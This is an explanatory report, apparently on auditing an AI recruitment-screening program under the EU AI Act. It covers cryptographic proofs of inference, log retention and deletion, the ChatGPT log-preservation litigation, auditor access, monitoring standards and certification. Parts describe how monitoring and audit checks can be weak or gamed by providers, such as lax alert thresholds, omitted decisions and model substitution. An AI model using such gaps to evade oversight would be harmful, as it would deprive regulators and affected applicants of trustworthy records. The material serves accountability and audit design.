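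*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a way to check a computation without repeating all of it. The provider commits to all the intermediate values with a Merkle tree and then reveals a selected part. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas an earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove a full computation by Llama-2-7B. Checking took 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for zkLLM. The method is faster because it checks only part of the computation, so it can miss a false value elsewhere. Each proof also includes some of the model's weights, which a provider may not want to reveal.

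### Proving each computation

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. To use one, the provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the model's weights without disclosing them. It then attaches to each response a proof that the committed model produced it from the given input. The auditor can check the proof without seeing the weights, repeating the computation or trusting the provider's hardware.

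Until recently this was practical only for fairly small models. Solberg credits zkLLM (2024) with proofs for models of up to 13 billion parameters in under fifteen minutes each. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) presents a much larger system called FlashProve. It is meant partly to let users detect when a routing service secretly substitutes another model to save money.

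According to Solberg, who developed a rival system, FlashProve can prove computations by Llama 4 Maverick, and one H100 handles about 111 tokens a second. The model has 400.7 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for any one token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. If each application came to 1,024 tokens, one H100 would take about 26 hours to prove a day's 10,000 calls, so the employer would need two to keep up.

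By default, each FlashProve proof checks only one token of the output. That may be enough for a program that answers with a single number, but not for one that writes an assessment. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply against a looser standard. FlashProve does not check the random choices many models make between possible words, and a reply that someone has cut short still passes verification.

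Solberg's own system, Sable, covers the whole reply, including random choices and when the model stops. For the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B, proving 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds on one GPU and cost 6.4 cents. Proofs for the models Solberg tested took 41 to 50 times as long as the computation itself. If each application came to 4,096 tokens, proofs for all 10,000 would cost the employer $640 a day and require 11 GPUs. Proofs for a random 1% would cost $6.40 a day.

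Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, though. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights. The employer would pass that number on the second day if it had a proof made for every application. The system therefore suits auditors of models whose weights are already public. Each proof is also large, at about 135 megabytes for 4,096 tokens, and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core.

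Both systems prove the computations of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary rounding is too unpredictable to prove exactly. That version does not always match the original. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions, and FlashProve's version of its model differs from the original at 6.8% or 9.4% of positions, depending on the text. The provider must use the whole-number version for its real decisions, because a proof about that version is no evidence of what the original did.

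Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, tries to prove the computations of models as companies normally run them. The system took 450 seconds of GPU time on a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, and part of its zero-knowledge argument remains unfinished. Proving time also varies with the proving method and the hardware. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that proving computations on just 16 tokens with ordinary processors took an average of 104 seconds for the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and 526 seconds for a larger version.

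The table compares the main options. The costs come from different tests, so small differences between them mean little.

| Method | Model size in the test | Cost | What an outsider has to assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation, in the *Attestable Audits* prototype | 8 billion parameters | 48 times the GPU price; perhaps 5 times with suitable GPUs | The manufacturer is trustworthy and nobody has broken into the enclave |
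| Repeating a random sample | Any model the auditor can run | About 1% extra for a 1% sample | The log gives the exact inputs, and honest repetitions agree closely |
| Revealing part of a computation | 7 billion | 5.8 milliseconds to commit | Cheating affects the parts that the checker sees |
| Sable | 32 billion | 41 to 50 times the computing time | The cryptography and the checking software are sound |
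| FlashProve | 400.7 billion | 70 to 95 times the ordinary cost | The cryptography and the checking software are sound |

Rerunning a random sample of the screening program's decisions is the sensible starting point, because it takes few resources and an auditor can explain the result to a court. If the provider won't let anyone else run its program, the employer should ask for attestation. Cryptographic proofs now require little enough computation to use on a sample of decisions, or on one that an applicant disputes, but only if the program's model is one of the few that proof systems support. With any of these methods, the employer still has to reconcile the number of decisions with an outside count, because a provider could supply valid proofs for the decisions it discloses and omit others.

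### Strong evidence about a weak monitor

None of these methods shows that the monitor was effective. Suppose the employer set its alert threshold at 0.30 instead of 0.80. The program could then shortlist one group at a third of the rate of another without triggering an alert. If the log were complete, its scope declaration accurate and every entry signed in an enclave, the auditor would still have strong evidence only that the software compared selection rates each Monday and raised no alert.

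The same applies if the comparison software puts applicants in the wrong groups. A cryptographic proof would confirm that the software ran correctly, even though the calculation itself was wrong. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that a high grade on a badly designed audit provides only "well-attested irrelevance". To learn whether a monitor detects a fault, testers must introduce one deliberately.

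## Keeping the records and giving inspectors access

An inspector can check a log only if it still exists and its owner lets the inspector read it. The employer may lawfully delete its logs before an applicant complains, and some of the records needed to settle the complaint may belong to another company.

### How long the AI Act requires records to last

Article 19, which AESIA reproduces in its guide, requires the provider to keep automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer, according to the AI Act Service Desk. Each party has to keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". Other laws, especially data protection law, can set a different period.

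Technical documentation must be kept much longer. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping*, the provider must keep it available to regulators for 10 years after the system goes on the market, along with quality management documents and any decisions by notified bodies. The technical documentation includes signed test reports and the post-market monitoring plan. In year five, a regulator could therefore read the monitoring plan, but the logs showing whether the provider followed it might have been gone for years.

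The time limits for enforcement don't match the six months either. Under the European Union's 2026 amendment, the AI Office, which supervises certain AI systems for the European Commission, generally has five years after an infringement ends to act on it. The office can order a company to retain data, but an order can't restore what the company has already deleted.

### A complaint in month eight

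Suppose the Act's duties already applied in March 2026, when the program gave application 6,130 a score of 61 and the employer rejected it. The employer deletes each entry after exactly six months, so it deletes this one on 11 September. On 13 November the applicant complains, after meeting several other people from the same region who were also rejected.

The applicant still has the rejection email and a copy of the application. The outside witness still has the log's root for that day, but nobody can calculate a score from it. If the provider has kept program 3.3, an auditor could run the applicant's copy through it. A result of 61 would suggest what happened in March, but it wouldn't show whether a recruiter ever opened the application or how other applicants from the region fared. Losing that comparison is probably the most serious loss, because discrimination complaints usually depend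 on it.

Six months is only the minimum retention period. The employer should find the latest date on which a rejected applicant could bring a claim under national law, then add some time for news of the claim to reach the people in charge of deletion. It can keep the totals from the weekly comparisons for years, since they describe groups of at least 500 people and pose little risk to any individual.

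The employer also has to be able to find the records it keeps. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that the policies cover a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs. An auditor can test retrieval by asking for a log entry from five months ago.

### Logs that another company holds

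The screening program may run on the provider's servers and send each application to a language model hosted by a third company. The employer then has the scores and reviews, the provider has the prompts it wrote, and the model's developer may have a record of what the model received and returned. Article 26(6) makes the employer responsible only for the logs it controls. Article 19 doesn't directly cover the model's developer, which isn't the provider of the high-risk system.

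The developer's records may not last long. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) says that the company removes inputs and outputs from the logs of its API, the connection through which other companies' software uses a model, after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them. OpenAI never logs them for business customers with a "zero data retention" agreement. These policies protect privacy, but by month eight the only record of the model's answer would be whatever the provider had saved.

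The 2026 amendment requires the provider and the model's supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The employer isn't a party to that agreement, so it needs its own terms in the purchase contract. Those terms should require the provider to save each exchange with the model as it happens and send the employer a copy every day. The employer then controls the copy, so its own duty to keep logs covers it. Without such a term, an employer could reduce the logs it has to keep by leaving as many as possible on the provider's servers.

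### The conflict with data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how much personal data companies can keep. They may hold only what they need for a stated purpose, a principle called minimisation, and must delete it when they no longer need it. People can also ask a company to erase their data or give them a copy.

The conflict is mild for the first six months because the right to erasure doesn't cover data that the law requires a company to keep. After that, the employer needs another reason to keep the data, such as defending itself against legal claims, and should write down which records it needs and for how long. The possibility that old applications might be useful one day is unlikely to be enough. Longer retention also helps applicants who use their right of access, since someone who asks for their score in month eight can't get it if the employer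 has deleted it.

The strictest rules cover sensitive data such as ethnic origin, which the employer may need for its weekly comparison. The 2026 amendment lets deployers of high-risk systems use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, under safeguards carried over from the Act's original Article 10(5). The safeguards require the employer to delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first, and to give no other party access. On a cautious reading, "other party" includes an outside auditor. The employer should therefore save the totals before deleting the data, and run the auditor's calculations on its own computers.

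### Deleting personal data without breaking the log

Deleting an entry from a hash chain looks the same as tampering. The employer can avoid this by keeping personal data out of the chain or making it unreadable there.

With the first technique, the log contains only a hash of each application, so the employer can later delete the application from its separate store without changing the log. The employer can also send the applicant the random number that protects the hash from guessing. In month eight, the applicant can then use that number and an exact copy of the application to show which log entry is theirs, provided the employer has kept the entry.

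An employer can pseudonymise records by replacing each name with a code and keeping a separate table that links the codes to the names. The data usually still counts as personal while the employer holds the table. Even after the employer destroys the table, an unusual career history may identify someone.

The employer can also encrypt each applicant's records with a separate key and destroy the key when the records are due for deletion. Destroying the key also makes every backup unreadable, which is otherwise hard to achieve. This method fails if someone has kept a copy of the key or if the encryption becomes breakable later.

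| Technique | What the employer destroys | What an auditor can still prove | What the auditor can no longer prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hash in the log, data elsewhere** | The application | The program gave this score at this time; an exact copy matches the entry if someone has the random number | What the application contained, if no copy exists |
| **Pseudonyms** | The table of names | Every score, version and selection rate | Which score belonged to which applicant |
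| **Encryption key** | The applicant's key | How many encrypted records there were, in what order, and that nobody altered them | What the records contained |

An employer could misuse any of these techniques to get rid of embarrassing records. AESIA's guide says somebody must always authorise and document the destruction of records. The employer should put that documentation in the protected log, with the reason for the deletion and the date it was due. If 10,000 applications arrived on 11 March, the auditor should find 10,000 deletions on the scheduled date, and should ask about any made on other dates.

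### What storage costs

Cost is not a good reason to delete the screening program's log. The 1.83 million records from six months take up about 7.3 gigabytes at four kilobytes each, which leaves room for later entries about reviews and rejections. Ten years of records would take up 146 gigabytes.

Full transcripts from an AI agent are much larger. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps per application, and each step adds 20 kilobytes of documents, tool results and reasoning. The transcript comes to 400 kilobytes, about as much text as a 65,000-word novel. Many agents send the model the whole transcript so far at every step. If the employer saves every request in full, the first takes 20 kilobytes, the second 40 and the last 400, for a total of 4,200 kilobytes. The table assumes storage costs two cents per gigabyte per month.

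| What the employer keeps | Size per application | Six months of records | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short log record | 4 kilobytes | 7.3 gigabytes | $0.15 |
| Agent transcript, each part saved once | 400 kilobytes | 732 gigabytes | $15 |
| Every request saved in full | 4,200 kilobytes | 7.7 terabytes | $154 |

The employer could afford even the cost in the last row, but a company whose agents handled 10 million such tasks a day would pay about $154,000 a month. Saving each part once and rebuilding the requests when needed cuts the cost by about 90%.

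People's time costs more than storage. At 250 words a minute, an auditor would need more than four hours to read one transcript, and somebody may first have to remove other people's personal data. Transcripts of single agents may not be enough to reconstruct a decision. Guda and colleagues found that one decision about a customer could be spread across an agent that fetched documents, another that reasoned about them and a third that combined the results, so they also had to record the messages between the agents.

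### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

A lawsuit can override a company's deletion schedule and its users' wishes. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and in January 2025 they asked the court to make it preserve all of ChatGPT's output logs. US magistrate judge Ona Wang refused, but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. By May the company had not said whether it would. Wang then ordered it to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even where a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2025).

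A district judge upheld the order in June, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). The two sides later agreed that OpenAI's general duty to preserve logs would end on 26 September, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already saved, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to a list of website domains.

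The order applied only to future deletions, so it could not recover chats OpenAI had already deleted. It also had no effect on customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had no records of theirs. An applicant to the screening program who sued in month eight would face the same two problems.

In *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* (2025), Maatman, Donoho and Ryan advise companies to build systems that can pause deletion by user, region or product line. If an applicant sued over warehouse jobs in March, the employer could keep those records, and the keys to them, while continuing to delete the rest.

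In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for deleting logs and concealing its ability to search them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. OpenAI replied in August that the publishers had mischaracterised events and were objecting to routine practices, as Mealey's reported in *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026).

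### Who sees what

Different people need different parts of the record:

| Who | What they can usually see | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Deployer** | Its own logs, applications and reviews | The provider's internal records, unless the contract covers them |
| **Auditor** | Log entries and selected applications, in confidence | The contract and data protection law |
| **Regulator** | Documentation and logs; source code as a last resort | Whatever the companies have kept |
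| **Court** | Records relevant to the dispute | Protective orders, samples and redactions |
| **Public** | Summaries and published roots | No individual records |

The employer must tell applicants that it uses the program. They can ask for their own data but not for anyone else's.

Providers may refuse access by claiming that their scoring method is a trade secret, and Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes such claims as a real challenge for enforcement. The AI Act partly addresses this by requiring regulators and notified bodies to protect trade secrets, including source code (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 78*). Under *Article 74*, regulators can see source code only if they need it to assess whether a system meets the Act's requirements, and only after other checks have been exhausted or proved insufficient.

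An auditor can check most of the employer's claims without seeing any trade secrets. The auditor needs the program's version number, its scores and the times of the reviews, and a provider would struggle to justify keeping any of these secret. The provider would have a better case for withholding the model's weights.

### Secure rooms, redacted copies and queries

In a secure room, the auditor reads complete records on the company's equipment and takes away only notes that the company has checked. METR's investigators had a similar arrangement when they worked at OpenAI's offices. The auditor can follow up anything odd, but has limited time and tools, and other experts can't repeat the analysis later. Because the company chooses which records to load, the auditor should bring the roots from the witness and check the records against them before reading.

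Redacted copies can leave the building, but the redactions may remove the evidence. The publishers in the ChatGPT case allege that OpenAI made billions of redactions that obscured the names of news outlets and journalists, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Sanctions Fight Over ChatGPT Logs*. Someone searching for copied journalism would look for those names. Similarly, if the employer blacked out the name of every university, an auditor couldn't discover that the program rejected everyone with a foreign degree. Replacing each name with a consistent label, such as "foreign university 12", would preserve the pattern.

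Redaction also changes an entry's hash. To prevent this, the employer can hash each field with a different random number, then combine those hashes into the entry's hash. It can then reveal the score but give only the hash of the name, and the auditor can still check the entry against the root.

Removing names doesn't guarantee privacy. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* argues that, with a little work, people can trace much of almost any large "anonymised" dataset back to individuals. The court in the ChatGPT case relied on de-identification but also cut the number of logs from tens of billions to 20 million and restricted how the parties could use them, as described in Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026).

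The publishers had wanted all the logs so that they could show trends, while OpenAI's expert called 20 million a statistically valid sample, according to The Decoder. Whether a sample of that size is enough depends on what one is looking for. If the sample is random, something that happens in one chat in 10,000 would appear about 2,000 times, but something that happens in one chat in a billion would probably not appear at all. The logs also have to come from the right period, because even a very large sample taken after a system is changed can't show how it behaved before. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

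In a query arrangement, the auditor writes a calculation, the employer runs it on the full log, and only the totals leave the company. This suits the weekly comparison well, especially where the comparison uses sensitive data. But the auditor learns only the answers to the questions asked, and has to trust that the employer ran the right calculation on the right data. Attestation can help confirm that the employer did so.

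Even totals can expose individuals. If one query shows that 82 of 500 applicants in a group made the shortlist, and a second query that leaves out one person gives 81 of 499, the auditor knows that this person was shortlisted. The employer can prevent this by adding a small random error to each total, but this makes the answers less precise. With an error of up to five people either way, the reported figure could be anything from 77 to 87. If 20% of the most-selected group made the shortlist, the impact ratio could appear to be anything from 0.77 to 0.87, and the auditor couldn't tell whether the true ratio was below the alert threshold of 0.80.

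Auditors should state in their reports what access they had. An auditor who ran only queries can report that the groups they asked about had similar selection rates, but not that the program treated every applicant fairly.

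## Choosing the technical standards to judge the records by

An auditor who can read the employer's whole log still needs criteria to judge it by. Suppose one group had 1,000 applicants last week, and the program shortlisted 158 of them and failed to read the files of 40 others. It shortlisted 20% of the most-selected group. Two auditors can read this log correctly and reach different findings. One divides 158 by 1,000 and then by 20%, gets an impact ratio of 0.79, and finds that the employer missed an alert. The other leaves out the unreadable files, divides by 960 instead of 1,000, and gets 0.82, which requires no alert.

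A technical standard can settle such questions in advance. The standards now available for AI monitoring mostly leave them open.

### What two auditors need in order to agree

A standard needs five parts before two competent auditors are likely to reach the same verdict on the same records:

| Part | Example for the weekly comparison | Dispute it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| **Testable requirement** | Software compares selection rates across all applications every seven days | Whether an occasional check by hand counts as monitoring |
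| **Threshold, or a rule for setting one** | An impact ratio below 0.80 raises an alert | Whether 0.79 is acceptable |
| **Test method** | Unreadable files count as applications that the program did not shortlist | Whether to divide by 1,000 or by 960 |
| **Common data format** | Every entry has a field "shortlisted", with the value "yes" or "no" | Whether a score of 61 meant rejection on that day |
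| **Conformance test** | Checking software must find all 20 faults planted in a sample log | Whether a fault is in the log or in the auditor's software |

Thresholds are the hardest part to standardise, because no single figure suits both an insulin pump and a recruitment program. A standard can instead give a rule, such as "monitoring must detect within seven days any fault that changes 5% of decisions". Each company would work out its own threshold from the rule, and an auditor could repeat the calculation.

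The European Commission applies some similar criteria when it decides whether to accept a standard under EU law. It described its checklist in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The standard's wording must leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests must be reproducible. Its requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it.

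That last criterion matters because many AI standards set requirements for companies rather than their products. A procedure standard might require the provider of the screening program to have a process for investigating complaints. A product standard might require the program to record its version beside every score. A data format standard might specify the version field's name and format. A provider could have an excellent complaints process but a program that records no versions, so an auditor who has checked only the procedures knows little about the logs.

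### ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, covers AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and reviews through which an organisation runs its AI work. The organisation decides what to monitor, how and when, then reviews the results and corrects problems. An annex lists controls to choose from, including one on keeping event logs while a system is in use. An employer that compared selection rates once a year, as it had planned, could probably satisfy the standard.

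Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. The Commission considered using ISO/IEC 42001 for this but ruled it unsuitable because the standard and the Act differ on the meaning of "risk" and on the purpose of the management system. The Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, while ISO/IEC 42001 defines it more broadly as the effect of uncertainty, which an organisation can apply to its own objectives. A fault in a hiring system that wrongly rejects 100 applicants a day might cost the employer almost nothing but still be a serious risk under the Act.

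A comparison by BSI (2026), which sells the European alternative, identifies more specific gaps. For the provider's duty to monitor its system after sale, ISO/IEC 42001 includes only an evaluation of the organisation's performance. It does not cover reporting serious incidents or communicating with authorities.

EN 18286 is that alternative. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), it covers how providers set up, run and maintain a quality management system, including documentation and control of the system throughout its life. It should therefore help an auditor check whether the provider has a procedure for each duty in Article 17. But it applies to every sector, so it is very unlikely to set an impact ratio for recruitment. It is also a standard for providers, so it doesn't cover the employer's weekly comparison.

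The Commission prefers standards that set requirements on products, but EN 18286 sets requirements on how a company works. The Commission still accepted it, presumably because Article 17 also regulates how a company works.

### The logging standards and open formats

ISO/IEC 24970 and prEN 18229-1, the drafts that helped the employer decide which events to log, are closer to product standards. Smith explains that the international standard supplies the technical content, and the European one links it to the AI Act through an annex that matches clauses to legal requirements. This division follows the 1991 Vienna Agreement, under which ISO and its European counterpart avoid developing the same standard twice.

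*Artificial intelligence* (iTeh Standards, 2025), a draft of ISO/IEC 24970, contains many requirements, but most depend on the provider's assessment of risk. For example, the provider must log relevant inputs and outputs at a frequency that is technically feasible and "allows risk to be managed". One auditor might accept a daily entry for the screening program, while another might require an entry for every application. A more useful clause requires the technical documentation to recommend how often and how widely to monitor relevant events. If the provider recommends a weekly comparison, an auditor can check whether the employer ran one.

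The draft is weaker on protecting the log. It requires the provider to identify its requirements for integrity, but lists checking that entries are complete and unaltered only as something logging "can include". The clauses do not require a hash chain or an outside witness, so a provider could decide that ordinary access controls are enough.

The European draft requires traceability to reflect the possible harm, which is a loose rule for setting a threshold. Two providers could assess the harm of a wrongful rejection differently and so keep very different logs.

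By June 2026 ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final draft stage, the last before publication, and the European draft was out for comment. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, an entry in a database of technology standards, still listed the standard as a final draft on 5 December 2026. Such databases can lag, so an employer should check ISO's own catalogue before naming the standard in a contract. The European edition may take longer, since iTeh Standards lists a publication date of June 2027.

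The draft leaves each provider to decide how to format its records, a problem that open data formats address. For example, the open-source project OpenTelemetry publishes common names for recording which model a program called, how much text it processed and which tools an agent used. Sharing these names is more helpful than only agreeing to use JSON, a popular way of laying out data, because two JSON files can use different names for the same thing. But a common format does not determine how many alerts are too many, or whether a recruiter must review them.

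| Standard | What it helps an auditor check | What it leaves open | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ISO/IEC 42001** | Whether an organisation follows the management process it has set up | What to measure, and what result is acceptable | Published December 2023 |
| **EN 18286** | Whether a provider has the procedures that Article 17 requires | Thresholds for a particular system; the deployer's monitoring | In force as a harmonised standard since October 2026 |
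| **ISO/IEC 24970** | Whether a provider considered the main kinds of event and justified its choices | Frequency, data format and protection against tampering | Final draft at the last listing |
| **prEN 18229-1** | Whether logs allow a regulator to confirm the version and the intended purpose | How much traceability is enough | Out for comment in June 2026 |
| **Open formats** | Whether entries from different systems mean the same thing | Which results are acceptable and who must act on them | Available now |

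No standard in the table contains all five parts. The best combination for the screening program is probably EN 18286 for the provider's procedures, the logging drafts as a guide to which events to log, and an open format for the entries. The employer's contracts with the provider and the auditor then have to contain the rest, including the thresholds, the rule for counting unreadable files and a sample log with known faults.

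### What a presumption of conformity does

A harmonised standard has a legal effect that an ordinary standard lacks. The Commission's reply to the Ombudsman sets out how a standard acquires it:

1. The Commission sends a request to one or more of the recognised European standards organisations: CEN, CENELEC and ETSI.
2. A committee of experts writes a draft, and anyone may comment on it during a public enquiry.
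3. The Commission assesses the finished standard against the law and the original request.
4. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal.

From then on, the law presumes that a provider following the standard meets the requirements the standard covers, which lawyers call a presumption of conformity. A provider can still use another method, but it has to show that the method meets the law. A regulator can still challenge a provider that relies on the standard, but has a harder case to make. Parliament or a member state can object if it thinks the standard falls short, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw the reference.

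Since 1985, the EU has limited product legislation to essential requirements and left the technical details to standards. For a toy or a lift, those details are often measurements, but a standard for AI monitoring may leave them to the company. A vague standard with legal force could leave a regulator worse off than no standard at all. For example, if the Commission accepted prEN 18229-1 in its draft form, a provider that wrote a careful risk assessment and then logged very little could claim the presumption of conformity with Article 12, and the regulator would have to dispute the assessment.

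The presumption also does not extend to the employer's duty to monitor under Article 26(5). The Commission's request for standards covers Articles 10 to 15, 17 and 43 of the Act, which include the provider's logging and quality management. Even when CEN and CENELEC have finished every requested standard, none will create a presumption for the employer's weekly comparison, so the employer's own testable claims will remain the main criteria for an audit.

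### Why the European standards are late

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law, to deliver the standards by April 2025. The organisations missed that deadline, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The Commission revised its request in June 2025 and extended the deadline to August, which they also missed.

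Some of the problems were already visible in February 2025, when about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. They objected to the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to start the high-risk duties only when standards and other support were available, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported. The proposal also set latest start dates of December 2027 and August 2028, which would have applied even if the standards were not ready. The final amendment dropped the link to standards and kept those dates as fixed start dates, citing the lack of standards as one reason for the delay.

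CEN-CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of technology rules. It was the first harmonised standard for the AI Act and came 41 months after the original request. A week later, the Parliament's timeline still listed the rest as under development. A provider that wants to build its logging around a harmonised standard therefore has little time before December 2027.

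Article 41 of the Act allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" where standards are missing or inadequate. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to do so, but it was prepared to reconsider if the finished standards failed its assessment. In the meantime it could issue guidance, which would help providers but would not give them a presumption of conformity.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

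The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Companies can follow a code of practice to show that they comply. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for these models.

This is largely due to timing, since the rules for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, about a year after the Act's publication, while EN 18286 took more than three years. A code can also change more quickly than a standard that needs agreement among national bodies, which helps while methods for assessing the most capable models are still developing. The Commission presents the code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards, but according to the Parliament's timeline, only a harmonised standard can create a presumption of conformity.

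According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the code's Commitment 8 requires a company to assign four responsibilities for serious risks: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The company must describe this arrangement in its published safety framework or in the version it gives the regulator. It must also provide enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture.

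An auditor can check whether the company has made someone responsible for monitoring, and can look at that person's budget. But the code requires "appropriate" resources without giving a figure, and two auditors could easily disagree about whether a company's risk culture is healthy. The Commission's report includes a detailed checklist for assigning responsibilities because that measure most needed clarification, and the checklist should make audits of the organisation chart more consistent. To judge the monitoring itself, the auditor still needs thresholds and test methods from elsewhere, most likely the company's own framework.

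### Who writes the standards

CEN and CENELEC are private bodies. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, writes the standards for high-risk systems, and Commission officials attend but cannot vote.

The Commission defends industry's large role in standard-setting by arguing that turning a legal duty into a technical specification takes people who know how the systems work, and that companies will be the main users of the result. A committee without engineers might require systems to log an event that no program can detect. International standards work also helps a provider that sells the same screening program in Europe and Asia, because the provider can build one logging system instead of two.

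Critics object that outsiders cannot see whose interests shape the text. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, examined 143 members of JTC 21 and found that 55% came from companies (54 members) or consultancies (24), and 9% from civil society (Euronews, 2025). Microsoft and IBM had four members each. The Commission cites a questionnaire that JTC 21's own inclusiveness group began in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

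Both figures could be correct, because the share outside industry would rise from 45% to 62% if the 24 consultants described themselves as independent. Outsiders can't check this, because the questionnaire results are on a platform that requires a login and the committee's membership list doesn't give professional affiliations. The committee's code of conduct also bars participants from revealing without consent who else attended.

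Consumer and small-business groups help write the standards. ANEC, which represents consumers, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). Small Business Standards leads the working group that produced the standard. The EU funds both organisations, but the Commission acknowledges that such groups struggle with the length of the process and the cost of taking part.

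Price is another barrier. The German standards body DIN sells a draft of EN 18286 from €149.80 (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026). In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the Public.Resource.Org case that the public interest requires disclosure of harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission reads the ruling as applying to a standard only once its reference appears in the Official Journal. A rejected applicant can therefore ask to see EN 18286, but has no such right to the drafts, minutes or expert contributions behind it.

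The European Commission (2025) told Corporate Europe Observatory that it was "not responsible" for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it. The group complained to the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. After Anjinho opened an inquiry, the Commission accepted that it had to monitor the process in detail and assess the final drafts, as the Court had held in 2016. It still maintained that it could not interfere in technical content that met the legal requirements.

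Anjinho decided the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that its review of finished standards was meaningful. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and suggested ways to do so. Her office announced the request two days later (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her suggestions do not bind the Commission, which has only limited control over private organisations.

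The deeper objection is that some of the choices are political, and opening the meetings would not answer it. Galvagna (2023) argued in *Inclusive AI governance* that standards bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights. The European consumer organisations ANEC and BEUC, in *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), call for lawmakers to delegate no lawmaking to such bodies.

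The employer's threshold of 0.80 shows why this is difficult. It lets the program shortlist one group at four-fifths of the rate of another without an alert. An engineer can calculate how often chance would produce such a gap, but that doesn't settle how much inequality job applicants should have to accept. If a committee writes 0.80 into a harmonised standard, a private body decides this for the whole of Europe. Leaving the threshold out of the standard lets each provider decide for itself and perhaps still receive the presumption of conformity.

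A better division would leave test methods, data formats and conformance tests to the technical committees, and have a public authority set the thresholds that affect people's rights, after open consultation. The Commission could use its power to write common specifications to set these thresholds. It would need engineers' advice to avoid thresholds that no system could meet, but the people affected would at least know who had chosen them and whom to ask for a change.

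## Certifying a monitoring system

Few of the people affected by the screening program, or the companies considering it, will ever read a log. Many will rely on a certificate instead. To judge a certificate, they need to know whether it covers an organisation, a product or a person, and what the certifier did before issuing it.

### What a certificate covers

| Object | Example | What a reader learns | What a reader doesn't learn |
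|---|---|---|---|
| **Organisation** | The employer's certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems | The employer had a working process for managing its AI when the auditors visited | Whether the weekly comparison would catch a biased update |
| **Product** | A certificate that program 3.3 records every score with its version and job type | Version 3.3 met those requirements in the certifier's tests | How version 3.4 behaves, or whether anyone reads the alerts |
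| **Person** | The head of recruitment's certificate from a course on AI oversight | This person passed an exam on a certain date | Whether this person investigates alerts |

A provider that advertises its program as "ISO 42001 certified" is wrong, because ISO (2023) describes the standard as covering a management system "within the context of an organization". CEN adopted the text unchanged as a European standard in March 2026, but the "EN" added to its name does not make it a harmonised standard.

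### How an employer obtains a management-system certificate

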